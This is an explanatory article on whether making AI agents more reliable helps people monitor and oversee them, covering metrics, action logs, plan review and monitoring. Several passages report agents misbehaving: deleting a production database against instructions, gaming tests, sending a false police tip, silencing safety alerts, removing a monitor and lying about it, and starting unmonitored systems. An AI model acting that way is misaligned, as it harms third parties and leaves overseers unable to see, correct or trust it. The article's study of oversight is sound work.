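# Whether Making AI Agents More Reliable Makes Them Easier to Monitor and Oversee

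## What reliability and oversight mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as running code, querying a database or sending messages. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) breaks an agent into a language model that picks each next step, the tools that carry it out, and a harness, the surrounding program that connects the two. People who depend on an agent usually want it to do its job reliably, and they also want someone to be able to see what it is doing and stop it. It is not obvious whether making an agent more reliable helps oversight, hinders it or has little effect on it.

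Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that prevents customers from logging in if their email addresses contain a plus sign. The agent reasons in writing that the fault is probably in the code that checks addresses. It calls a search tool, gets back a list of files, opens one and finds a pattern that rejects plus signs. It edits the pattern and runs the project's tests, but two fail. After reading the error messages, it writes that there must be a second copy of the pattern on the server, edits that copy, runs the tests again and reports success.

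That whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls with their inputs, and results is the agent's trajectory. The reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers or acts, is called its chain of thought (CoT). A busy developer may read only the closing message and the changed lines of code. The rest of the trajectory would show whether the agent repaired the address check or, say, deleted the two failing tests.

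### Four properties, apart from accuracy

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet carry over to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet, or under what conditions it will run. The Princeton group looked instead at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics.

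Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The metrics cover the outcome (whether a coding agent fixes the bug every time), the path (whether it takes the same kinds of action in the same order) and the time, money and computing it uses.

An agent is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change. For example, a tool may time out, a database may return its fields in a new order, or a user may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy.

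Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence and has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the agent is right, so a calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims to be 80% sure. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

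Safety here means only how often an agent breaks its operators' rules and how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, goes further. It draws on the Princeton metrics but doesn't combine any of them into an overall score.

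All four differ from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. Two agents might each succeed on 60% of runs, but one solves the same six tasks out of ten every time, while the other solves any given task on six attempts out of ten. A company can keep the first agent away from the four tasks it cannot do, but it can't do this with the second, which may fail at any task. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish the rate of failures from their nature.

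An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it can claim full confidence every time without error, so reliability may not seem to need separate attention from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfectly accurate agents but think it has little practical force for any others. For agents working alone where mistakes are serious, they judge that reliability stops mattering as a separate concern somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They did not measure this threshold, and a deployer whose agents make only minor, reversible errors could reasonably set it much lower.

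### Scoring consistency

The metric for outcome consistency deserves a closer look, because it shows how far reliability can drift from usefulness. Run each of T tasks several times, and let p be the share of runs that succeed on a given task. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The expression comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p). That variance peaks at 0.25, when an agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

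With five runs, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1 on that task. An agent that succeeds four times has p = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, so a single failure lowers the score by nearly two thirds. Three successes give 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because (0 − 1)² = 1. Of the two 60% agents above, the one that always solves the same tasks scores 1 and the other scores 0.04.

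An agent that fails every time on one kind of task, such as issuing refunds, is useless to a customer who needs that task done, but its consistency helps an overseer, who can write a rule that keeps such tasks away from it.

This formula corrects an error in the preprint's version. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public dashboard, the earlier formula gave any task a zero unless all its runs agreed. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. The preprint's consistency figures, some of which still circulate, are not comparable with the current ones.

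### What the measurements found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, with a simulated customer, a bookings database and company policies. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

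Each model attempted each task five times, with the setting for output randomness at zero wherever the developer exposed it. In further rounds, the study reworded the instructions, injected faults into tool calls with a probability of one in five, and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model then checked the trajectories for broken rules. The study acknowledges that using a model for this introduces reliability problems of its own.

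Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. How small the gains look depends partly on the scale: across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The Princeton researchers expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They therefore doubt a straight-line projection from their earlier data, which would reach full reliability in about three years.

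The pattern is easier to see on the dashboard's pages for single models. The figures below are for the airline tasks and come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*. Random guessing would give a discrimination score of 0.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
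| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |

Accuracy nearly quadruples from the oldest model to the newest, but outcome consistency barely changes. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency score of 0.761 must come largely from tasks it almost never solves, because an agent that succeeded on a fifth of its attempts at every task would score about 0.36. GPT-5.5 gets a similar score mostly by succeeding.

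Calibration improved clearly on both benchmarks. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Consistency stayed weak, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when requests were reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

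Later work supports parts of this and complicates others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that between 18% and 46% of them gave varying results, depending on the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on tasks that ask an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. However, the sample is small, and the agents passed 93% of their runs on average, which left little room for their results to vary.

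Agents that succeeded 93% of the time reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and none did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. Stated confidence was correlated with the number of error messages the agent had encountered, which had no relation to whether it succeeded. The calibration gains on GAIA and τ-bench evidently do not transfer to every kind of work. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, matters more to a reviewer deciding what to check, and it is inconsistent in both studies.

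### Approving, watching and investigating

Oversight is people's ability to know what an agent is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) stresses live oversight, in which humans monitor an agent in real time and override it where necessary. But people also oversee agents before they act and after they finish, and they need different records at each point.

Before the coding agent puts its fix on the live website, the harness can show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve that one action. The reviewer sees the proposed action and, if the agent has written one, the plan it belongs to. Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review with making coding assistants popular despite their imperfect reliability, since a person can catch a bad suggestion before it does any damage. Approval helps only if the agent stops for it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent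 that used websites on a person's behalf, once made a purchase without the required confirmation from its user.

A monitor is a person or program that checks an agent's actions and chain of thought for signs of error or misbehaviour while the agent works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervision at this stage because review of finished outputs misses errors and no test before release can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. People cannot follow several agents that act faster than anyone can read, so other models do much of the monitoring. Rabanser and colleagues point out that these models inherit the limits of the agents they supervise. A monitor that raises alarms too readily also wears out the people who respond to them, but making it less sensitive lets harmful actions through.

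Investigation happens after the agent has acted and relies mainly on the action log, a structured record of the agent's tool calls, inputs, results, times and permissions. After an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, approving or watching its actions could no longer help, and people could only establish what had happened and try to prevent a repeat. Rabanser and colleagues want incident reports and post-mortems for agents, modelled on those used in aviation. But an investigation cannot restore what an irreversible action destroyed, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that rollback cannot do so either.

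These records differ in how much trust they deserve. The harness can write the action log without relying on the model's account, but the log shows only what the agent did, not why. The chain of thought may explain why, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its action. A model can instead write a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from whatever record is available, whether an agent did a given thing, and researchers now measure it in its own right.

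### Where the disagreement lies

Part of the disagreement is about how to define reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes human oversight, permissions and sound reasoning in what a reliable system has to get right. Under this definition, a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning is still a failure, and an agent that hands a doubtful case to a human has behaved reliably. This makes a reliable agent easier to oversee almost by definition. The Princeton definition separates reliability from oversight, so the link between them is an empirical question.

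One view is that work on reliability makes agents easier to oversee. Developers who want a dependable agent have it keep logs, write plans, state its uncertainty and reason in text, all of which an overseer can use. The opposing view is that dependable agents end up with less oversight. People check a system less closely when it usually works, a tendency called automation complacency, and they trust it with larger jobs and wider permissions. An agent may also behave better while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. A third view treats reliability and monitorability as separate properties, so a change to an agent can improve both or improve one at the other's expense. Which view is right depends on what users do as agents improve, whether written reasoning stays informative, and whether fewer errors make up for weaker review.

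Rabanser and colleagues give the third view some support when they warn that an agent can have qualities their metrics measure, such as being consistent, robust and calibrated, "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". For example, a coding agent might get failing tests to pass by weakening them. It could do so on every run, however the developer phrased the request, and be justifiably confident that the tests would pass. If the benchmark used those same tests to measure success and nobody had written a rule against altering them, the agent could score well on all twelve metrics. The study does not cover value alignment or deliberate attacks, and the researchers worry that organisations will treat a good reliability score as sufficient grounds for releasing an agent when it is only a necessary one.

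## Why logs and repeatable behaviour help overseers

A developer debugging an agent and an auditor investigating one both start with a bad result and need to find the step that caused it. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a single early decision may have caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a way to find that step automatically and treats debugging and auditing as two uses of the same search.

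This overlap is the best reason to expect reliability work to help oversight. A company may not want to pay for a record that only auditors read, but it needs a record anyway to debug its product. Pan and colleagues propose that AI developers adopt a routine reliability engineers already use, called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). Developers report each failure, trace its cause and correct it. An overseer can use the same reports to judge whether the agent should keep its permissions.

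Pan and colleagues also point out that counts of AI incidents can rarely be turned into rates, because hardly anyone records how much work the systems did. Five wrong refunds are alarming if an agent issued 50, but much less so if it issued 50,000. A log that covers successful runs as well as failures gives overseers that total.

### Tracing a wrong refund

To serve both purposes, an action log should show who asked for the work, which agent acted, which agent started that agent (its parent), the tool, its inputs, the result, the time and the permission the agent relied on. Suppose a passenger buys two $210 airline tickets on one booking and asks for a refund on one, but the airline refunds both. In the invented log below, a desk agent talks to the passenger and passes payment tasks to a refund agent. The log also stores the passenger's original message.

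| Step | Time | Agent | Started by | Tool and input | Result | Permission used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | Desk | Customer | Find booking K7Q2 | Two tickets, $210 each | Read bookings |
| 2 | 10:02:09 | Desk | Customer | Check refund rules for K7Q2 | Either ticket refundable | Read policies |
| 3 | 10:02:14 | Desk | Customer | Start refund agent: "Refund K7Q2" | Agent started | Delegate refunds |
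| 4 | 10:02:18 | Refund | Desk | Get amount paid for K7Q2 | $420 | Read bookings |
| 5 | 10:02:21 | Refund | Desk | Pay $420 to customer's card | Paid | Refund up to $500 |
| 6 | 10:02:26 | Desk | Customer | Send message: "Your ticket is refunded" | Sent | Message customers |

The refund agent sent the money at step 5 as instructed, and the "started by" column traces the request back to the desk agent. At step 3, the desk agent asked for a refund on the whole booking without mentioning that the customer wanted to return only one ticket. The developer can see that the hand-off needs fixing and the payment tool doesn't. The auditor can see that the $500 limit allowed the payment without anyone's approval, and can search the log for other refunds that followed a similar hand-off.

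If the log had left out inputs, step 3 would show only that one agent started another, and the search would probably have stopped at step 5. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that did web research or fixed software, and experts marked the decisive step in each. A language model that could browse the complete record picked the same step as the experts in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs to each step, and to 17% when the description of the task and system was also removed. With the complete record and the ability to re-run the system from a suspect step to test its guess, the model reached 33%.

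Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures from an older collection that kept only the agents' outputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of these cases, a developer could not reliably tell where the failure began.

### What standards and the law require

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents. Each model call, tool call or agent start becomes an entry with its own identifier, start and end times, and the identifier of the operation that triggered it. These entries are enough to rebuild the order of events and to connect a refund agent to the desk agent that started it. Recording the inputs and results of tool calls is optional, partly because they may contain personal data. A developer who leaves them off would know that the payment tool ran at 10:02:21 but not how much it paid. Leaving them off protects customers'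 privacy, but if Chen and colleagues' results carry over, it makes many failures much harder to trace.

Pan and colleagues would add two kinds of log entry. One covers the agent's memory, since something it stored last week can affect what it does today. The other covers policy gates, which are external checks that can refuse an action and that the agent cannot waive. If the log includes refusals, overseers can see what the agent tried to do as well as what it did.

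Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The companies that provide or use a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. However, Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't explicitly require an entry for an agent's parent or for the permission behind a tool call. An airline's refund agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

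The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. For now, the companies that run agents decide what most agent logs contain.

### Why a familiar route helps

A log is easier to read if the agent behaves much the same way each time. Suppose the desk agent has handled thousands of refunds by finding the booking, checking the rules, paying the refund and then writing to the customer. A run in which it pays before checking the rules stands out, and a short program can find it without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

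Rabanser and colleagues measure this trajectory consistency in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs when an agent repeats a task. The other compares the order of actions, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's and dividing by the length of the longer run. If one run goes "find, check, pay, message" and the next goes "find, pay, check, message", the first score is 1 because the frequencies are identical. The second score is 0.5 because matching the order takes two substitutions in a sequence of four.

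The agents in the Princeton tests were less consistent in the order of their actions than in how often they took each one, and auditors often care about order. An agent that pays before checking the rules breaks procedure, but its action frequencies are the same as if it had checked first. If the agent also changes the order of its harmless steps from run to run, the one reordering that matters is hard to spot. The frequency measure also ignores inputs, so it counts a $420 refund and a $210 refund as the same action.

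Some automated tools already look for departures from an agent's normal route. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes one, called OAT, that learns the usual course of successful runs and flags steps that stray from it, so experts don't have to label failures step by step. But because OAT trains only on successful runs, it may flag an unusual step that is a sensible response to an unusual customer. Missed errors are a worse problem for an overseer. If the desk agent garbles every hand-off in the same way, the garbled hand-off is part of the normal route and doesn't stand out.

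Normal behaviour also depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini and many Claude models took more actions on harder questions, but *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of agents across dozens of benchmarks, found that Claude models usually took a similar number of turns whatever the difficulty. The two studies used different tasks and harnesses, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, an overseer would need to establish what is normal for each agent and type of work, and again after each update.

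Repeatable behaviour also helps investigators find the cause of a failure by re-running it. If an investigator changes the hand-off at step 3 and the correct refund goes out, that is good evidence about the cause, but only if the agent would otherwise have made the same mistake again. An erratic agent might have got the second run right anyway. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour as well as investigate it. Introducing the report, Jordan Taylor lists logging, incident response and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight.

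### How well people and models find the faulty step

A complete log of consistent behaviour is useful only if someone can find the fault in it. Chen and colleagues' 30% is not unusually low. *FALAT* (2026) reports that the best language model working alone, Claude Sonnet 4, found the faulty step in 38.8% of failures by automatically assembled agent teams and 18.9% of failures by hand-built ones. *FALAT*'s method, which follows the dependencies between steps, raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. The models tested are older, and stronger ones may do better.

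Much higher figures come from tests on planted errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a failed run by how likely each was to be the cause, using little more than the words and fragments of words in each step. It found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 failures that researchers had created by inserting a known error, but in only 27.1% of naturally occurring failures from Chen and colleagues' collection. Even with planted errors, it was right only 49% of the time overall on types of agent system missing from its training data, no better than always choosing the last step.

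The program is more useful for drawing up a shortlist. On a separate set of 126 natural failures, its first choice was right 37% of the time, but its top three included the true fault 78% of the time. Those runs averaged about nine steps, and three steps picked at random would have included the fault 35% of the time. A reviewer with this shortlist would usually need to read about a third of the run, although nobody tested whether reviewers then recognise the fault.

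Part of the difficulty is that people disagree on the right answer. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the point where failure becomes inevitable, given whose job it was to catch mistakes. If the airline had told its refund agent to check every amount against the customer's message, they would blame step 5, where the agent missed its chance to recover, rather than the garbled hand-off at step 3. Their experts labelled the decisive step independently and reached an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, two experienced annotators had the simpler job of sorting 200 failed trajectories by type of failure, and reached 0.66 on a similar scale. A Gemini model doing the same job scored 0.51 against the human labels.

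AI judges disagree even more. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and several OpenAI models read 40 trajectories to locate the agent's failures. Ten were decoys in which the agent had succeeded. Claude's answer matched GPT-5.5's exactly on 19 of the 40 and GPT-6 Astra's on only eight. Counting answers within three steps of each other as matches raised the figure for Astra to just ten. A human reader and Claude both generally avoided marking failures in the successful runs. They could tell that a run had gone wrong but usually couldn't tell where, and they put most of their labels at steps where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or did not change.

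Low scores may therefore understate how much these tools help, since a model can miss the official step and still identify a real mistake. They also mean that an auditor should not rely on a single reader, human or AI, to determine who or what was responsible.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how ordinary users cope with these records. Each study had 12 participants, who used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the people affected noticed.

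The second study tested different summaries of finished runs. When the agent's answer was wrong, people who saw a flowchart of its steps caught the error 39% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who missed errors often said the process had looked reasonable. The tasks differed between summary designs, so the gap is only suggestive, but an agent that follows the expected steps can reassure readers who should be checking what each step produced.

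For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had 12 participants, so all but the largest effects are uncertain.

One participant believed an agent's log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant could not have found the error by reading the log alone. A log should therefore record what the shop's website returned as well as the agent's description of it.

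### Two failures in 2026

A log protects people only if someone or something reads it in time and the agent cannot interfere with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more resources for this than most companies, but each had a failure in 2026 in which one of these conditions was not met.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), the model was taking part in a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*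 (Hindustan Times, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic seems to have had the evidence from the start, in stored records of its models' runs. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese report, the company began reviewing these records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and only later moving on to tests that used real websites. The records let Anthropic work out what had happened, but too late to stop the false tip to the police or warn them promptly.

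The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search through Anthropic's records for models that had reached the open internet. People could not have done this by hand, because reading one transcript every second without a break would take one person about 15 years.

At least part of the log reading therefore has to be automated, and it has to look for the right things. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a program that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might still have missed the Philadelphia tip, because that test was supposed to use real websites. A simpler rule that held back any form addressed to an outside organisation would have been more likely to catch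 it. After its review, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

OpenAI's agents interfered with the monitoring itself in two cases, which The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates to 3 and 6 October. In the first, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages in the company's chat app. While repairing a testing system, the agent applied that instruction to automatic safety alerts and had them switched off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but they no longer reached anyone, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. In the second case, an agent copying code from another project removed a monitor from its user's program, then denied it when the user asked.

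Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work, and neither was under attack. OpenAI did not rate either case at its highest severity level, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The company could still use its records to reconstruct both episodes in detail later, including a moment when a second agent warned against silencing the alerts. But OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour and is still trying to find out whether they were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

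The second case also shows why an agent's own report cannot replace a log. The user asked the right question and got a false answer, but a record made outside the agent would have exposed the missing monitor. Chen and colleagues captured their trajectories with a small program placed between the agents and the language model, without changing the agents. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report, notes that OpenAI monitors its coding agent Codex in the service that handles requests to the model, where the agent cannot reach it. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, American security and standards agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October in which they urge developers to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway.

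Protecting the agent's own log is not quite enough, because agents can start other programs. OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new system with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety argument for how it monitors each type of workload, and to automatically shut down any workloads that fall short.

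## Why checkable plans and stated uncertainty help overseers

A log shows what an agent has already done, which is too late if the agent has deleted a database. A written plan lets people object first. Developers mostly have agents write plans because long tasks tend to go wrong without them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 497 real software bugs, with and without a standard plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check that the change works. The agent fixed fewer bugs without the plan, whichever of the four language models it used.

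Overseers can use such plans too. Developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts, often in the middle of other work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every action is under strain as a form of oversight because people get used to the prompts and stop reading them. It lists plan review among the alternatives. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent presents everything it intends to do, and the user edits or approves the plan as a whole and can still interrupt later.

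### From draft to comparison

Suppose a developer asks an agent to merge two customer databases, a job that might take several hundred tool calls. The agent first looks through both databases without changing anything and drafts a plan:

1. Back up both databases.
2. Match customers by email address.
3. Copy the older records into the newer database.
4. Delete the older database.

The developer knows that families often share an email address, so step 2 would combine different people into one customer. She takes two minutes to change the step to match on name and date of birth as well, and to have the agent keep the old database for a month. She would have had much more trouble spotting either problem if the agent had asked her to approve the copying one batch of records at a time.

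Approving an agent's plan can add to later review or largely replace it, depending on how the user approves it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users can approve a plan and then check each edit by hand, accept all edits, or leave the checking to an automated reviewer. They can also send the agent back to keep planning.

The last step is to compare what the agent did with what the developer approved. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out a routine for this. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for unresolved choices that would affect the result and asks the user about them. Before reporting back, it reviews any failed tools and material changes to the plan, and then the results. It always reviews the results if it carried out a plan, and by default it also does so if the work took ten tool calls or five minutes. The agent then corrects the work, asks a question, or reports a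 conclusion and its limits.

The agent does these reviews itself, so they cannot replace a log kept outside the agent. Such a log would show whether the backup finished before the agent copied the first record, and a short program could check that order against the approved plan.

xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for obvious bug fixes or renaming. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it and reviewing its output. Some worked in isolated test environments because they could never be certain what an agent would do.

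### What the rejection figures show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan comes at a natural pause and deals with choices the user cares about.

But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different one. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent, seven of them added personal preferences at the planning stage. Someone who sends back a sound plan because she wants a different programming library has controlled the agent without catching an error. People also tend to ask for plans when the requirements are unclear, so the first drafts of those plans will often need changing.

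The figures also don't show that users rejected the bad plans. If they had rejected 39% of plans at random, 61% of the harmful ones would have gone ahead. The 3% figure is hard to interpret too, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that users are right to approve. Anthropic separately tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt, but it reports no equivalent test for plans.

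### Whether people recognise a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did test people with flawed plans. The study recruited 347 people online to use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, and analysed the results of the 248 who remained after exclusions such as failed attention checks. Three tasks began with a perfect plan and three with a flawed one. Participants were in one of four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions as it worked. After the planning stage, everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The study counted this judgement as right if the person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one.

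The ranges below run from the lowest group average to the highest.

| Task | Original plan's quality (1 to 5) | People who judged the plan rightly | Plan quality where people could edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11–27% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 11–21% | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 3–10% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 80–97% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 82–90% | 4.6–4.8 |
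| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 4.6–4.7 |

Someone who trusted all six original plans would have been right half the time. As a group, the participants who could not edit plans did about as well, at 50% to 51%. He and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of the requirements. One participant left them mostly unchanged because "they looked fine".

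Editing helped with one flawed plan and harmed all three perfect ones. The flawed plan, for a currency task, put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions. Every attempt at this task failed when people could not edit the plan, and 10% to 13% succeeded when they could. Most people didn't apply the one-action rule, even though the tutorial had explained it. Taking part in planning also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and people who did so were less confident in the plans.

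Of 717 runs that began with a top-rated plan, 235 still failed, almost always because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or couldn't produce a valid action. That failure rate is out of date because the agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. The finding about people may still hold, since a stronger model's mistakes probably look at least as plausible. But the participants worked on invented tasks, and a developer reviewing a plan for her own database has background knowledge they lacked.

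More recent work suggests that plans make agents behave better, even if people remain poor at catching errors. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but when such actions did occur, those arrangements did not improve people's success at stopping them to the same degree. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement.

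### When the agent departs from the plan

Usually, nothing forces an agent to follow its approved plan. The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, and after an hour's work the plan may be a few lines at the top of a long record of files and error messages. Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories to see how closely agents follow their instructions. They scored how many of the planned phases occurred, how many came in the right order, and whether the agent added phases of its own. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores.

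Suppose an agent finds the faulty code, changes it and submits the result, without writing a test before or after. It has completed two of the four planned phases, so it scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order. It added nothing, so its third score is 1. The overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproducing test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13% on average. Repeating the plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the others' about the same, but all four models fixed more bugs.

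Some departures were sensible. Each model fixed a few bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers read, the planned approach failed because the agent wrote a faulty test and then kept trying to satisfy it. The researchers suspect that the models may have seen some of the correct fixes in training. Since a departure may be a mistake or a good decision, an overseer should treat it as a reason to look more closely.

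These plans were standard instructions from developers, and agents might more faithfully follow a plan that a user has just approved. The scores also cover only the type of work and its order, so an agent merging databases could score well by completing every phase in sequence, even if it copied the wrong records.

Plans are least informative about what an agent will do when something fails. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. A reviewer could have approved "share the report with the team" without foreseeing that Claude might publish it. Plan approval therefore works better alongside separate controls on actions that are irreversible or send data outside the organisation. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions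 themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

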